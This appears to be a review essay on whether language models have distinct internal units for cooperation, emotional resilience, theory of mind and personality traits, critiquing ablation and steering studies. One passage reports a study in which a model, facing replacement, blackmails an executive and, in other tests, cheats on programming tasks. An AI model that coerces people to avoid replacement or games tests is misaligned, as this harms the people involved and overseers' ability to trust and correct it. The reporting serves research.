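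Adding more stories makes the test a little stronger. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of localizers by having GPT-5 write 1,400 new items based on materials from brain-imaging studies. In a story from the localizer on economic games, a computer glitch turns Nora's fair offer to Ben into an offer of 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The same story appears in both sets, once with a question about what Ben believes about Nora and once with a question about how much money he gets. Since only the question and its answers change, the story's vocabulary cannot explain a difference in activation.

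Tsvilodub and colleagues removed theory-of-mind units from 20 models and used units with t-values near zero as a control, which avoids the problem with the lowest-scoring units. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance slightly more than removing the control units. The effects were 0.25 and about 0.19 on the log-odds scale of their statistical model. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy would fall to about 54 percent without the theory-of-mind units and 55 percent without the control units.

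Most of the harm, then, came from zeroing that many units, regardless of which ones. The score probably matters too, because only attribution patching estimates whether a unit affects the answer. Testing both scores on the same hidden units and stories, with the same intervention, would show how much the choice of score matters.

### Damage that spreads to language

Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with *pragmatic reasoning*, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal meaning of the words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two had a correlation of 0.68. As with SocialEval's accuracy scores, this could just mean that more capable models do better at both.

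The ablation results are more informative. Removing units found with theory-of-mind localizers also harmed pragmatic reasoning, again slightly more than removing control units did (0.30 against about 0.23 on the same scale). Tsvilodub and colleagues cautiously conclude that models use some of the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning.

They also expected the removal to harm pragmatic reasoning more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly support this. Removing the units found with two of the localizers harmed the models' ability to track objects' locations in a story roughly as much as it harmed theory of mind. The shared units may therefore support a general ability that both kinds of social task require, such as remembering where things are.

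Only the localizers based on beliefs and economic games found units whose removal did more harm than the controls. The localizer based on speakers' intentions did not, although it seems the closest to pragmatic reasoning. The harm from removing the units did not clearly depend on model size, which ranged from under 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. This doesn't support the idea that social abilities become more separate in larger models, but it doesn't directly test SocialEval's claim, which compares several abilities within each model.

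In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed individual weights and found an even clearer case of general damage. They scored each weight by the average square of its gradient on theory-of-mind questions, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would hurt the answers. They then excluded weights that were also important for ordinary web text, a set difference like the one in SocialEval, and replaced the remaining weights with an average value.

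Changing about 0.001 percent of the weights lowered theory-of-mind scores in most of the models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score fell from 60.6 to 50.9 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. Changing random weights had no comparable effect. These results don't by themselves show that a tiny set of weights is responsible for social reasoning.

But the models also became worse at copying text they had just read, and most did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Many of the most affected weights are in the attention layers, where they help the model use word order. Llama encodes word order by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on a token's position, and the changes disrupted the pairs with the strongest activations. A person who cannot keep the events of a story in order will fail a false-belief test even if they have no trouble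 understanding other minds.

The scores for different kinds of story don't show an effect specific to reasoning about mistaken beliefs either. Wu and colleagues tested false-belief stories and control stories in which the character is not mistaken. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell more on the controls (11 points) than on the false-belief stories (4 points), but in the instruction-tuned version it fell more on the false-belief stories (38 points) than on the controls (10 points). Wu and colleagues also report only the setting that did the most damage in each model, which exaggerates the effect.

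The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that the results suggest models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that theory-of-mind questions are hard to answer without knowing the order of the words.

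### Separation within the social domain

Even if social reasoning had its own units, separate from those for mathematics and physics, cooperation and emotional resilience could share all of them. The evidence for a social domain is that different social tasks share units. If every social task in the study by Han and colleagues had used exactly the same units, that evidence would have been stronger, but there would have been no separation within the domain.

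There is room for separation within the domain, though. An overlap of 8.6 percent means that two social tasks typically share about 16 percent of their top units. The other 84 percent are on only one of the two lists. The nine tasks cover a wide range:

| Kind of task | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions (3 tasks) | Ali praises or shames Wei in front of the class | Wei feels proud or ashamed |
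| Beliefs and goals (2) | Ali goes to the gym or the library every day | Ali wants to exercise or study |
| Relations (2) | Ali makes Wei feel worse or better | Ali is coercing or helping Wei |
| Norms (2) | Ali lets a colleague take the blame, or refuses to lie for a friend | Immoral or moral |

The lists could differ because models have separate units for emotions, goals, relations and norms, or because the tasks have different answers. Attribution patching scores a unit by its effect on particular words, so a unit that makes "proud" more likely than "ashamed" will rank highly for one task and perhaps no other, even if the model works out what happened between Ali and Wei in the same way every time. Some of the differences may also be noise. The overlap between lists from two halves of the same task would show how much, but Han and colleagues do not report it.

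Their average covers all 36 pairs of social tasks, so it can't show whether two emotion tasks share more units than an emotion task and a norm task do. They also sorted the 46 tasks by shared units, but stopped at four groups to match the four domains. Dividing the social group further would show whether it splits by kind of task.

None of the nine tasks is about emotional resilience. The emotion tasks are about what someone feels after an event, not how they could stay calm or recover from it. The task closest to cooperation, a choice between helping and coercing, has only 204 pairs, the fewest of any social task.

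## Are there separate neurons for traits, emotions and cooperative choices?

Researchers can make a language model's answers kinder, more anxious or more generous by changing selected units or directions inside it. This work is more relevant to cooperation and emotional resilience than the studies of theory of mind are. But few of the researchers checked whether a change meant for one interpersonal ability left the others alone, and the most direct check, on personality traits, found a lot of spillover.

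The traits are the Big Five, the set psychologists use most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness is the closest to cooperation, and emotional stability (low neuroticism) is the closest to emotional resilience. The match seems fairly good, because the finer traits that Deng and colleagues list include trust, morality and cooperation under agreeableness, and anxiety, anger and immoderation under neuroticism. SocialEval has a skill resembling each of these, such as anger management for anger. However, the BESSI measures skills, whereas traits are tendencies.

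### Opposite ends of one trait

Deng and colleagues looked for trait units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has as many hidden units as Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, the model answered about 36,000 questions about everyday dilemmas in two opposite roles. Units were labeled by the role in which they were active more often, such as "agreeable" or "disagreeable". This method identified around 20,000 units per trait, or about 4 percent of the total. For example, the activation of unit 12,975 in layer 15 was mostly positive in agreeable answers and mostly negative in disagreeable ones.

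To make the model more agreeable, they raised the activations of the agreeable units and stopped the disagreeable ones from going above zero. Units with a larger difference between the two roles got a larger boost. A second language model then rated how strongly the answers expressed the intended end of the trait, from 1 to 5. Adding the average ratings for the two ends gives a score out of 10:

| | Changing units | One-adjective prompt | Further training |
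|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.72 | 9.87 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 7.18 | 9.42 |
| Average of all five traits | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.61 |

These units clearly affect what the model writes. Changing them works about as well as telling the model to be agreeable or disagreeable, and much better than telling it to be neurotic or stable.

But comparing opposite ends of a trait can easily select units that several traits share. For example, a unit that is active whenever a text has a pleasant tone would be selected for both agreeableness and emotional stability, because agreeable answers are more pleasant than disagreeable ones and calm answers are more pleasant than anxious ones. Deng and colleagues do not report how much the sets of units for different traits overlap, or whether changing the agreeableness units also changed the ratings for neuroticism. Their results therefore don't show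 whether the units selected for one trait are specific to it or also affect a second interpersonal trait.

They tried raising two traits at once. In one example, a friend asks to borrow money that the model's character has saved for a course or holiday. With the units for agreeableness and neuroticism both raised, the character badly wants to help and worries about every possible outcome. Both traits are visible in the answer, so the two changes don't cancel out, but each change could still affect the other trait.

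The units also affect abilities that have little to do with personality. Raising the neurotic units lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge from 76.5 to 69.5 percent, while raising the agreeable units lowered it only to 76.0. Deng and colleagues noticed that the more neurotic model gave anxious, unconfident explanations, and they think this made its answers worse.

### Strong effects on readings, weak effects on answers

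Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared the five traits with one another and measured spillover between them. They used the 60 short statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait. The model, again Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, had to name the trait each statement describes.

They scored every hidden unit for every trait by ranking the 60 statements by the unit's activation and checking how close to the top that trait's statements came. Their measure, *average precision*, works like this for agreeableness:

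1. Go down the ranking and stop at each agreeableness statement.
2. At each stop, calculate what share of the statements so far are about agreeableness.
3. Average the 12 shares.

A unit that puts all 12 agreeableness statements first scores 1.

The top 10 percent of units for any two traits overlapped far less than two random lists would, but the scoring produces some of this apparent separation. A unit can't rank both the agreeableness statements and the extraversion statements above all others. If it responds equally to both, so that they alternate at the top of its ranking, it scores only 0.5 to 0.6 for each trait, lower than any unit that responds to just one. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method doesn't search for units that serve several traits.

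Their interventions are more informative. To make a statement about agreeableness look like one about neuroticism (which their questionnaire calls negative emotionality), they set the units selected for neuroticism to very high activations and, at the same time, those selected for agreeableness to very low ones. They then measured the effect in two ways.

The first measure was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect the trait from the model's activations. The experiment changed the top 30 percent of units for each trait in layer 16, or about 4,300 of its 14,336 units. For some traits, the probe's prediction switched to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of cases, and it seldom switched to a third trait.

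The second measure was the trait named in the model's own answer. Changing the top 30 percent of units in the whole model, roughly 138,000 for each trait, gave results of only about 50 percent at best. Changing the units in layer 16 alone had been enough to redirect the probe, but it hardly ever changed the model's answer to the intended trait.

The answers also showed much more spillover, meaning switches to a trait that was neither the original nor the intended one. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce and had relatively little spillover. For agreeableness and neuroticism, the traits nearest to cooperation and emotional resilience, spillover was about as large as the intended effect. When the researchers aimed for either of these, the model often answered "extraversion" instead, perhaps because extraversion shared more units with the other traits.

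So the spillover went largely to a third trait, and there is no sign that agreeableness and neuroticism are especially linked to each other. But the intervention produced the wrong trait about as often as the right one, so it is hardly evidence for a dedicated set of units. Each list includes 30 percent of the model's units, and many of those are probably not very selective.

Naming the trait in a sentence is also very different from showing it. Still, of these studies, only this one systematically measured whether changes aimed at one interpersonal trait produced another.

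Harada and Hamada also compared smaller and larger models from the same families, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Probes identified the traits about equally well in both. This does not support SocialEval's suggestion that interpersonal abilities become more distinct as models get larger, although all the models compared were far smaller than 70 billion parameters.

### Units for recognising emotions

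Most studies of emotion units are about how a model recognises an emotion in a text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, looked for units selective for six emotions and four rhetorical devices, such as metaphor and sarcasm, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted how often each hidden unit was active on texts with each label, then used entropy to measure how evenly its activity was spread over the labels. They kept the 1 percent of units with the lowest entropy, which should each respond mainly to one emotion.

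Their formula is

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + P₆ log P₆)

where each P is the share of tokens on which the unit is active for one emotion. Entropy only measures selectivity if the six numbers are first rescaled to add up to 1, and the published formula leaves this step out. A unit that is active on 30 percent of angry tokens and on no others would then score 0.36. A unit that is active on 0.1 percent of tokens for every emotion would score 0.04 and look more selective, although it has no preference at all. The researchers may have rescaled the numbers in practice.

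They first tested the selected units by setting them to zero, and the model became better at recognising five of the six emotions. They then developed "adaptive masking", which reduced accuracy for all six:

| Change in accuracy (%) | Units set to zero | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | −9.25 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −8.63 |
| Anger | +7.92 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −11.42 |
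| Disgust | +3.47 | −14.26 |

Adaptive masking changes a different, larger set of units. It selects the top 10 percent by the difference in average activation between texts that express the emotion and texts that don't. It then weakens these units instead of silencing them. If accuracy on a practice set does not fall, it adjusts the selection and weakens the units further.

The falls in the table come from separate test data, and similar ones appeared on another emotion dataset, so they aren't a fluke of the practice set. However, increasing the dose until the model gets worse could probably produce falls with almost any large group of units. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with random units, and they don't say whether weakening the anger units, for instance, made the model worse at recognising fear. The results therefore don't show that the units are specific even to one emotion,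 and the study didn't test an interpersonal ability such as cooperation.

Their results on layers are relevant to SocialEval because they also studied the 70B version of Llama-3.1. In the 8B model, the emotion units had low activations in the first 25 of 32 layers and peaked near the last layer. In the 70B model, activity was high in both the early and late layers. If cooperation and resilience units are distributed similarly, a map of a single layer could look sparse in one model and dense in the other just because of which layer the researchers chose.

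### Representing calm and staying calm

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for directions in the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another, and each direction can involve all of those numbers.

The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The vector for "calm" is the average activation over the stories about calm characters, minus the average over all the emotions. Patterns common in emotionally neutral text were also removed.

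The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changes which emotion vectors are active. SocialEval's inputs have no such control.

However, the emotion vectors are not independent. Those for similar emotions point in similar directions, and two dimensions account for about 41 percent of the variation among all 171 vectors. One runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other is related to intensity. Raising "calm" is therefore likely to lower "afraid" and "angry" somewhat.

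Sofroniew and colleagues then added or subtracted the vectors while the model worked. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This is how often an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail:

| Vector | Subtracted | No change | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
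| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The vectors had similar effects on programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. The model cheated about 5 percent of the time when "desperate" was subtracted most strongly and about 70 percent when it was added most strongly. Over the same range for "calm", the rate fell from about 65 to 10 percent.

Adding a calm vector makes the model behave better under pressure, which closely resembles emotional resilience, but it is more like giving someone a sedative than teaching them to manage stress. A person who regulates stress well notices it and brings it down. In the experiment, the researchers did this for the model by adding the vector. The results show that Claude has a representation of calm that affects its behaviour, but not whether anything in the model raises that representation when a situation becomes stressful.

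Regulation also requires an emotional state that lasts long enough to regulate, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing evidence of one. Their emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the emotion active while the model reads a message can differ from the one active while it writes the reply. They also trained a classifier to detect emotions that a character feels but doesn't express. It did well on texts like those in its training set, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

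Two of their findings are closer to regulation. They found a representation of "deflected emotion", which is active when, for example, a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. In SocialEval's anger-management questions, the model picks a line for such a character. The researchers also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. The representation of the other speaker's emotion seems to include how the current speaker might react, and they suggest that it could be part of an "emotional regulation" circuit.

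The study has no test of cooperation, but it does include a related check. Subtracting the calm vector made the model less likely to flatter users and more likely to be harsh with them. In one case, a user says that their paintings predict the future and that they are scared. The unchanged model disagrees politely and suggests ways to test the idea. With the calm vector strongly subtracted, it swears, tells the user that they are having a mental breakdown and orders them to see a psychiatrist. Social warmth, which SocialEval classes as a cooperation skill, evidently depends to some extent on the same direction as composure. (Adding "calm" increased flattery, so the effect isn't simply that a calmer model treats people better.)

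### Features for generosity

Economic games measure choices, which makes them a better test of cooperation than labels or stories. The simplest is the Dictator Game, where a player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this game to look for sparse autoencoder features that affect giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent of the money when told to be a "generous decision maker" and 22.1 percent when told to be a "selfish" one.

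Since the two prompts differ in only one word, the change in activations between them should mainly reflect generosity. The score of a feature is

A = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

where the two h's are the activations at the end of each prompt, d is the feature's direction, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A large score means that the change from selfish to generous moves the activations a long way in that feature's direction. The researchers repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, using different sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that were among the top scorers for every pair, always with the same sign, and then chose the 2,048 with the highest average scores. That is 0.024 percent of all the features.

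They also sorted these features by the kind of task that activates them. One group was relatively more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school maths problems. Another was more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The researchers then gave the model the generous prompt but replaced some features' activations with their values from the selfish prompt:

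| Features replaced | Fall in average giving |
|---|---|
| More active on multi-step reasoning (328) | 10.3 points |
| More active on quick judgements (327) | 1.0 points |
| Random selection from the remaining candidates | 0.6 points |

The control makes this one of the better causal results on prosocial behaviour. The features that matter most are also active on maths and logic problems, which suggests that the features aren't dedicated to social choices.

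Zhang and colleagues combined the features in the first two groups into a single steering direction and tried it in other games, including the Trust Game. In that game, an investor sends money to a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides how much to return. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money. Adding the direction raised this share to 43.2 percent, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 2.8 percent. Adding the direction also raised contributions to a common pot in the Public Goods Game. Both games involve cooperation in a fairly strict sense, since everyone can gain if the players trust one another or contribute.

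In a specificity check, the same direction had almost no effect on answers to three short reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it is unlikely that the direction simply produces larger numbers. But a puzzle with one right answer may be harder to influence than an open choice about money, and puzzles don't test a second interpersonal ability.

The researchers labelled some features "strategy" and others "sentiment" based on the words they make more likely, such as "split" and "minimal" for strategy and "hate", "sad" and "fun" for sentiment. Changing the strategy features had a large effect on giving, while changing the sentiment features had little. This suggests that the model's generosity doesn't depend much on features linked to emotional language. But this is only half of a double dissociation, because nobody tested how the strategy features affect emotional tasks. The sentiment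 features were also identified by the emotional words they promote, which is different from measuring emotional resilience.

### Ma's steering experiment

Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried a finer kind of control in the Dictator Game, aiming to change how much one social variable, such as the gender of the character the model plays, affects giving. Ma calculated a vector for each variable from the average difference in activations, for example between female and male characters, and removed its overlap with the other variables' vectors. Ma then kept only the part of the result that points along the "decision" vector, which separates giving half the money from giving nothing, and added multiples of that part to the model's activations.

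The last step undoes the separation. Suppose the decision vector is (1, 0), the gender vector is (2, 3) and the age vector is (1, −4). The parts of the gender and age vectors that lie along the decision vector are (2, 0) and (1, 0). These point in the same direction, so adding the gender part once is the same as adding the age part twice. Whichever variable one starts from, the intervention pushes the model towards or away from giving, so it can't be specific to gender.

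The results were also weak. Ma tried 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, with 1,000 games for each. Gender had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 combinations (17 percent), and female characters were more likely to give in 315 of those. They were still more likely to give when Ma subtracted the vector, and the strength of the intervention had almost no correlation with the size of the effect.

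The same pattern could have arisen even if the interventions did nothing. Before any intervention, the estimated effect of a female character was 0.21 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. If the true effect is 0.21, about a fifth of experiments this size would give a significant result by chance, and nearly all of those results would be positive.

Ma checked for spillover only onto the other variables in the game, such as the character's age and whether the players will meet afterwards, and did not test emotional resilience or any other interpersonal ability.

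### Cooperation in agents without language

The clearest case of units for cooperation comes from systems much simpler than language models. For *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2025), researchers at UCLA trained artificial agents to coordinate their actions for a shared reward, in a version of a task they had also given to mice. Disrupting the agents' cooperation-related units made them cooperate less. The agents were neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. They had no emotional resilience for the disruption to affect, so the result provides little evidence about whether cooperation and emotional resilience would be separate in Llama.

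### Cooperation and resilience in the same model

The two most relevant hints point in opposite directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, features linked to emotional language hardly affected giving, which favours some separation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, making the model less calm made it harsher towards people, which suggests a shared influence. Both results can hold because giving away money and speaking kindly are different parts of cooperation, and they may well depend on emotion to different degrees.

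A direct test seems feasible. Deng and colleagues found neuroticism units and Zhang and colleagues found giving features in closely related versions of Llama, so researchers could look for both in the same model, change each set in turn, and measure the effect on the Trust Game and on questions about keeping one's temper. If the abilities are separate, changing the giving features should mainly affect the game, and changing the neuroticism units should mainly affect the answers to the questions.

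## What does locating an ability show about how the model works?

If someone finds a set of hidden units that seems specific to cooperation, how much they have learned about the model depends on how they found it. Listing which units are active shows very little, and testing the model with those units removed shows more. Explaining how the model picks a cooperative response would require an account of what the units compute.

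### From activity to computation

Here are five findings about a unit, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Finding | What it takes to show it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is active during cooperation questions | A record of its activations | It is just as active on every other text |
| Its activity predicts that a question is about cooperation | A classifier tested on new questions, with similar wording for every ability | The model never uses this information |
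| Changing it changes the answers | An intervention, and the same intervention on random units | Any task would suffer |
| Changing it affects cooperation but not resilience | Tests of both abilities, and another set of units with the opposite effect | The unit does something general that cooperation needs more |
| Researchers understand what it computes | An account of its inputs, its calculation and how later layers use the result, which correctly predicts the effects of new changes | The account fails on other kinds of question |

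The ranking orders the findings by how much each shows about the mechanism. A stronger finding can hold for a unit even when a weaker one does not. A unit's activity is a particularly poor guide to its importance, as Jamaa and colleagues found when they removed the units that responded most to false-belief stories.

An account of the computation might be that some units in the middle layers represent what the other character wants, and later units make the model more likely to choose lines that offer it. One could test this by changing the represented wish from "wants help" to "wants to be left alone" and checking whether the model switches to a line that respects the new wish. Nobody has an account like this for cooperation or emotional resilience.

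### A double dissociation in numbers

Suppose we remove a candidate set of units for each ability in turn from Llama-3.1-70B. These are two possible outcomes, with the model's real English scores in the first row and invented ones below:

| | Cooperation | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 73.6 | 69.5 |
| **Separate abilities:** cooperation set removed | 60 | 68 |
| **Separate abilities:** resilience set removed | 72 | 56 |
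| **General damage:** either set removed | 61 | 57 |

If the abilities are separate, removing the cooperation neurons lowers the cooperation score by 13.6 points and the resilience score by 1.5. Removing the resilience neurons lowers cooperation by 1.6 points and resilience by 13.5, which makes the pattern a double dissociation. If the damage is general, removing either set lowers both scores by about 12.5 points. Someone who removed only the cooperation neurons and tested only cooperation would see almost the same drop in either case.

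Testing both abilities after a single removal isn't enough either. If we removed only the resilience set and the model scored 72 on cooperation and 56 on resilience, resilience might just be more fragile, since the intact model already does worse on those questions.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, demonstrated this effect in small networks that learned some patterns that followed a rule and others that didn't. The networks learned the regular and frequent patterns sooner and ended up with a larger safety margin on them. Removing units, removing connections or shrinking all the weights then destroyed the irregular and rare patterns first, so every type of damage produced a single dissociation in one undivided network. Removing the cooperation set in a separate test would rule out greater fragility as the explanation if it harmed cooperation but left resilience intact.

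One removal can harm cooperation more and another can harm resilience more, even when both abilities depend on the same units, if one removal does more damage overall. Suppose a mild removal leaves scores of 62 on cooperation and 68 on resilience, and a severe one leaves 50 and 40. Both scores are lower after the severe removal, so the two abilities may share units, with cooperation starting to decline earlier and resilience dropping sharply later.

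The separate ability scores in the table show that cooperation and resilience can't both depend on the amount of a single resource, provided that more of it never lowers either score. From the first removal to the second, cooperation rises from 60 to 72 while resilience falls from 68 to 56. The second removal would have to leave both more and less of the resource than the first, which is impossible. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof.

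### Double dissociations without dedicated units

Ruling out one shared resource doesn't show that each ability has its own units. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tense of regular and irregular English verbs. Undamaged, it got every verb right. A version that lost 80 percent of its connections before training scored 75 percent on regular verbs and 22 percent on irregular ones. Another version was trained with the regular ending often missing from its examples, as it might be for a child with a hearing difficulty. It scored 38 percent on regular verbs and 97 percent on irregular ones.

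These networks learned with their deficits, so they are more like children with developmental disorders than like a finished model that loses some units. A network that David Plaut described in 1995 is a closer parallel, because it was damaged after training. It learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, using some connections that ran forwards and others that looped back to refine the result. Removing forward connections mainly harmed its performance on abstract words, and removing looping connections mainly harmed its performance on concrete words. The network used both kinds of connection for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over this case is mostly about what counts as a "module".

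Cooperation and resilience could differ in the same way. Cooperation questions might depend more on units that track what each character wants, and resilience questions more on units that respond to emotional tone, although both abilities use both kinds of unit.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained a network with nine hidden units on logic problems, then removed one unit at a time and compared the effects with the units' activations. Without unit 5, the network made 192 errors, all on "if … then" problems. Without unit 6, it made 192 errors, all on "not both … and" problems. The activations showed that unit 5 was tuned to both kinds of problem, so it would be wrong to conclude from the errors that each unit handled only one kind.

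They conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside the network, but that behaviour alone can mislead us about what each part is specialised for. The kinds of errors a model makes can help clarify this. Han and colleagues found that removing language units left a model's reasoning mostly intact but introduced grammatical mistakes, while removing physical-reasoning units led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. We learn more about the units' roles from these errors than we would from two accuracy scores.

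Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes this happening in a network with only one mechanism, and attributes it to the tails of a bell curve. Random damage sometimes impairs one task more and sometimes the other, so a researcher who tried hundreds of sets of units and reported the two most opposite results would probably find a double dissociation. Testing those two sets on new questions would show whether the result was due to chance.

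### Why zero is an awkward replacement

The simplest way to remove a unit is to set it to zero. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, later layers have adapted to values around 5, and only the variation around 5 carries information. Setting the unit to zero removes that information, but it also shifts the activation by about 5, far more than any real text would. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that later units that matter for the task may then malfunction, even if the removed unit was irrelevant.

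Replacing the unit's activation with its average over some reference texts (here about 5) or its value on another text (perhaps 4.3) keeps it within or near its usual range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that these replacements remove only what varies across the reference texts and preserve what is constant, such as generic grammar processing.

The choice of reference texts therefore determines what the test measures. If we average a unit's activity over cooperation questions alone, we keep whatever the unit does the same way on all of them, including any signal that the question is about cooperation. Averaging over both cooperation and emotional resilience questions also removes that signal.

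### Why units may be the wrong level

*Superposition* means that a network represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two units are enough for three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 1 | 0 |
| Calm | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect calm by multiplying each of the two activations by its number in the "calm" row and adding the results. This gives 1 if the text is about calm and −0.5 if it is about teamwork or code, so a positive result means calm. The same method works for the other two concepts, as long as only one of the three is present at a time.

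Setting unit 1 to zero removes teamwork completely, while the checks for calm and code still give 0.75. Setting unit 2 to zero doesn't affect teamwork but makes calm and code indistinguishable. Teamwork and calm are therefore doubly dissociated, but neither has a unit of its own, because unit 1 is active for all three concepts and unit 2 matters as much for code as for calm.

An ability can also depend on attention heads, which a map of the feed-forward weights leaves out. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off many random groups of heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy each time and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. Switching off as few as five heads lowered performance on a target ability, such as mathematics or writing code, by up to 60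 percent and largely spared unrelated tasks.

That is strong evidence of specialisation, which Bair and colleagues found tends to be greater in larger models. But when they kept an ability's heads and switched off most of the others, the model did badly, so those heads are necessary but not sufficient for the ability. They also found "universal" heads, whose removal harms many abilities. The researchers did not test social abilities.

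Their regression assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. This assumption fails when one part of a model can do the same job as another. Suppose either of two sets of units is enough for cooperation. Removing either set alone leaves accuracy at about 73 percent, but removing both lowers it to 45 percent. Testing one set at a time would suggest that neither matters.

When one part of a language model is removed, other parts can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer led another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

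Part of the explanation is arithmetic, according to earlier work that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises. Models rescale their activations between steps to keep the overall size steady. If two contributions at right angles have sizes 3 and 4, their combined size is 5, and dividing each by 5 gives 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first leaves a total of 4, so the second grows from 0.8 to 1. The paper also mentions finding real backups by removing the main components first and seeing which others then become more important.

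If removing a unit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the unit is irrelevant. For example, if removing the cooperation set left cooperation unchanged at 73 percent, the set might be unimportant, or other units might compensate for its loss.

### Changing an ability somewhere else

Since changing a unit can change the output, it is tempting to conclude that the ability is located where the change works. The best-known evidence against this is about facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. To find where it carried a fact, such as Paris being in France, they used *causal tracing*:

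1. Add noise to the word "Paris", so that the model no longer answers "France".
2. Restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the probability of "France" returns.

They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared the edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model carries it, the two should rise together. At the layer normally used for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. For other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

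Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may correctly identify where the information is, but that doesn't establish where to intervene.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a behaviour, truthfulness. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best let a classifier tell true answers from false ones. Pushing these heads in a "truthful" direction worked much better than pushing random heads, apparent evidence that truthfulness is located there, but random sets of 16 often did just as well when the researchers used training to find the best possible edit for each set. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

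Making a model more agreeable by changing certain units doesn't show that agreeableness is located in them, unless equally well-chosen changes elsewhere fail to have the same effect. Steering along a direction also doesn't require a local group of units, because small changes across many units can add up to a larger one. For example, adding only 0.1 to each of the 4,096 numbers that pass between layers in Llama-3.1-8B moves the model's state by a distance of 6.4 (0.1 times the square root of 4,096).

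Location can still matter for removing something permanently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise invented people's personal details. They split the people into groups and let the training for each group change only its own random 5 percent of a pool containing most of the model's weights, so they knew where the details were stored. They then tested whether three methods for making a model forget changed the right weights more than the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, even though it suppressed the addresses well.

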